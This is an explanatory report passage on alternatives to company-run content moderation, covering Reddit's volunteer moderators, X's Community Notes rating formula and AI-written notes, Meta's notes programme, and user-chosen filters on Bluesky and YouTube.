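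Juries did better with 30 members, a test of news knowledge and a chance to discuss the posts. With all three features, a nationally representative jury scored 4.21, level with experts who didn't discuss their decisions. Increasing the jury to 3,000 members did not raise its score. Republicans preferred the best juries of ordinary people to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

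These ratings can help a company choose a process that people will accept, but they can't show that the process deserves acceptance. An expert panel might score well even if the company chose its members, paid them and ignored their advice, and a panel might score badly because it protected an unpopular speaker. To judge whether a panel's power is justified, users would need to know who appoints its members, whether it can overrule the company and whether it explains its decisions.

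### Volunteers on Reddit

Reddit leaves most moderation to the volunteers who run its communities. They write each community's rules, remove posts and ban people, while Reddit's staff enforce a shorter set of rules across the site. So a history community can require sources even if a joke community doesn't. Users who dislike the moderators can start a rival community, which is easier than leaving Reddit. However, the old community keeps its name and most of its members.

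The volunteers also write the rules that AutoModerator follows, such as removing posts that contain a certain word or link to a certain site. Lai and colleagues note that this keeps the tool entirely under the moderators' control. A moderator who disagrees with a removal can find the rule that caused it and change it, which nobody outside a company can do with the company's classifier.

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Shagun Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 Reddit moderators, including AutoModerator's creator. AutoModerator took over menial tasks and spared moderators some upsetting material, according to a summary in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024). But it also created work for moderators, who had to answer complaints from people it had wrongly banned and keep updating the rules as users' language and behaviour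 changed, according to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024).

Answering complaints about AutoModerator's mistakes can cancel out the time it saves. Suppose it handles 300 posts a day that a moderator would have read in ten seconds each, which saves 50 minutes. If it is wrong about 5% of them and all 15 authors complain, answering them at four minutes each takes an hour.

*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that removals by Reddit's human moderators were generally fair and more flexible than those by bots that strictly enforce fixed rules. More moderation may also make volunteers more biased about what they see, according to the study. Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor estimated in 2022 that Reddit's unpaid moderators together work at least 466 hours a day, worth about $3.4 million a year.

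The main objection to this system is that users don't elect the moderators. They usually have the job because they founded the community or an earlier moderator picked them. A user they ban out of spite generally has to appeal to the same team. The company could offer an outside appeal, but its staff would then be judging each community's own rules.

The volunteers' power also depends on Reddit. In June 2023 thousands of communities closed in protest against new charges for third-party apps. Reddit told moderators that it could replace those who kept their communities closed, and most of the communities reopened.

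### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Community Notes, on X, leaves a misleading post online and adds a correction below it. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) explains that until March 2022 a note needed only majority support. A note now needs support from raters who usually disagree with each other.

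Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the formula. X's software predicts each rating by adding four numbers:

- the average of all ratings
- the rater's generosity
- the note's helpfulness
- the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint

The software estimates the viewpoints of raters and notes from past ratings and places them on one scale, with opposing camps on either side of zero. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the software predicts a good rating, so a good rating counts little toward the note's helpfulness score. X publishes a note if that score reaches 0.40, the note's viewpoint is close enough to zero, and it meets other conditions.

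Suppose 70 people from one camp and 30 from the other rate a note, and 63 of the 70 but only 3 of the 30 find it helpful. The note has 66% support, so a majority rule would publish it. The formula attributes most of that support to shared opinion and would probably not publish it.

The formula also sets a higher threshold for notes with few ratings. If a note has ten ratings, they must exceed the software's predictions by an average of 0.76, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). With 100 ratings, 0.44 is enough. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note through, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte found nearly 180,000 that would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had.

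Notes on X work well when people see them. In research that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about Covid-19 vaccines accurate, and misleading posts with a note had 45% to 62% fewer reposts. But X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, and Mohammadi and Yasseri report that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. Published notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, when about 80% of the engagement with it has usually happened. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it prevents about a tenth of the total engagement.

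Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X published earlier. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 75.4% of the notes X had published, plus 35,945 others of similar quality. For notes that both systems published, it was typically only 0.9 hours faster, so a better formula would improve coverage much more than speed.

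### When software writes the notes

X has also tried to speed up the writing of notes. Since September 2025 it has let AI systems propose them, though only people can rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes published each day has grown by 86%. In June 2026, X's own AI writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X published. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no person had proposed a note.

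More notes need more raters. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, submissions grew to 1.59 times their earlier level while ratings per note fell by 35% (*Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026)), which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. X's software saves raters' time by dropping drafts that seem unlikely to win approval and deleting notes that get poor early ratings. Because it predicts approval from past ratings, it may drop an accurate note on a divisive subject.

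Such notes already have trouble winning support across the political divide. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none got enough support from both sides. Requiring agreement stops one side from using notes to attack the other, but it also lets either side block a correction it dislikes.

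DiResta also found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Raters still choose which notes appear, but only from those that have been written. X's published code and ratings at least let outsiders check how X uses this influence.

Outsiders can check less of Meta's version of Community Notes than of X's. Meta ended its US fact-checking partnerships in 2025 and has said it will release data like X's, but so far it publishes only a list of recent successful notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the news agency AFP had debunked. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers did and that its programme needs time. Meta could be labelling more posts while missing most of those AFP debunked if volunteers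 choose different posts from professionals. Before the 2026 midterms, about a quarter of Meta's notes concerned US politics, and many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context (Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).

Agreement between opponents is also a poor guide to truth where the formula does not capture how people are divided. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) points out that X's formula measures disagreement on one scale, while people may divide by ethnicity, religion and language at once. Rival parties from the same majority could then approve a misleading note about a minority. The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries at war and, at first, out of those with a history of organised disinformation. Meta agreed to follow the advice in part.

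### Filters that users choose

On Bluesky, anyone can set up a labelling service that marks posts, and users choose which services to follow and how strictly to apply their labels. Anyone can also build a feed that selects posts by its own method. Blacksky, for example, runs a moderation service and feeds for Black users. Singh and colleagues explain that labelling services and feeds both work from a public stream of every post, so their makers don't need the company's permission to see posts.

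This makes it easier to leave a particular moderator. Someone who finds a labelling service too strict can drop it and keep their friends and followers. But Bluesky's own moderation service is on by default, while people have to find and subscribe to outside services, which are therefore likely to reach far fewer users. Bluesky also runs separate services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. These apply automatically to people who connect from those countries, and users can't adjust them. Three of these services had issued 115 labels in total.

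People can also build their own filters. Wang and colleagues, who let users set the balance between precision and recall, turned their method into Puffin, a tool for YouTube creators. A creator describes in ordinary words which comments to catch, and a language model drafts a filter. Puffin then shows the creator comments that are hard to classify. When the filter makes mistakes, Puffin looks for a pattern in them and suggests changes that the creator can accept or edit.

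Ten creators, with audiences from under 500 to over a million, tried Puffin for three weeks. All of them built several filters, and six kept using it or wanted to. The trial was too small to show that most users would build filters, and creators have more reason than ordinary viewers to sort their comments. Puffin also gives creators editorial power over commenters, who may never learn that their remarks were moved to a filtered list, much as creators may not learn that a platform has demoted them.

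Like the tools that the Online Safety Act requires, personal filters also can't help a woman whose photographs other people can still see.

### What changes hands

| | Volunteer moderators | Community Notes | User-chosen filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Moderators can remove posts or hold them for approval | Viewers get context, usually late | Adults choose what to risk seeing |
| Creators | Rules suit the community, and a banned creator can try another | The post stays up with someone else's correction below it | They lose reach only among people who use the filter |
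| Accountability | Users know which team decided, but rarely have an outside appeal | Outsiders can check X's code and data, but not Meta's | Users can drop a filter, but commenters can't contest one |
| Left with the company | Site-wide rules, illegal content and the power to replace moderators | The formula, removals and, on X, most AI writing | Illegal content, blocks by country and the default filter |

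None of the three takes over the removal of illegal content, and companies have good reasons to keep that job. The law holds them responsible for it. A volunteer can't be expected to comply within an hour with an official order to remove terrorist material, and a regulator will fine the platform if nobody does. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) also says that notes don't replace the company's moderation, and that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

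Speed is another reason to let the company make the first decision. Bluesky's software typically labels pornographic posts within seconds, while X's notes take about a day. A review doesn't need to be as fast, so someone independent could still check the company's decision a week later and order it to restore the post.

Companies also say that central control is more consistent. This is a good reason for site-wide rules on things like death threats, which should be treated the same way in every community. The argument is weaker for lawful material, where people want different things. Companies also don't treat all users alike, as Meta's cross-check program showed.

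Protection from organised manipulation is a better argument for company control. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress chosen notes, and well-placed accounts could fake agreement between opponents. A company can see login addresses and other signs that many accounts belong to one person, and it can't publish all of these without helping the manipulators. But when a company makes all the decisions, a government or an owner with strong political views has only one organisation to influence. A company could instead remove fake accounts and let real users judge the notes.

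Under these arguments, companies have little claim to decide alone how to rank lawful posts for adults. No law requires one ranking for everybody, and a user who chooses a poor filter mostly affects their own feed. EU law already makes the largest platforms offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Regulators could also require platforms to offer a choice of outside filters when someone opens an account, much as the EU requires phones to offer a choice of web browsers. Otherwise most people would probably keep the company's default. Someone would have to pay for the outside filters, and a service that charged its users might protect only those who could afford it.
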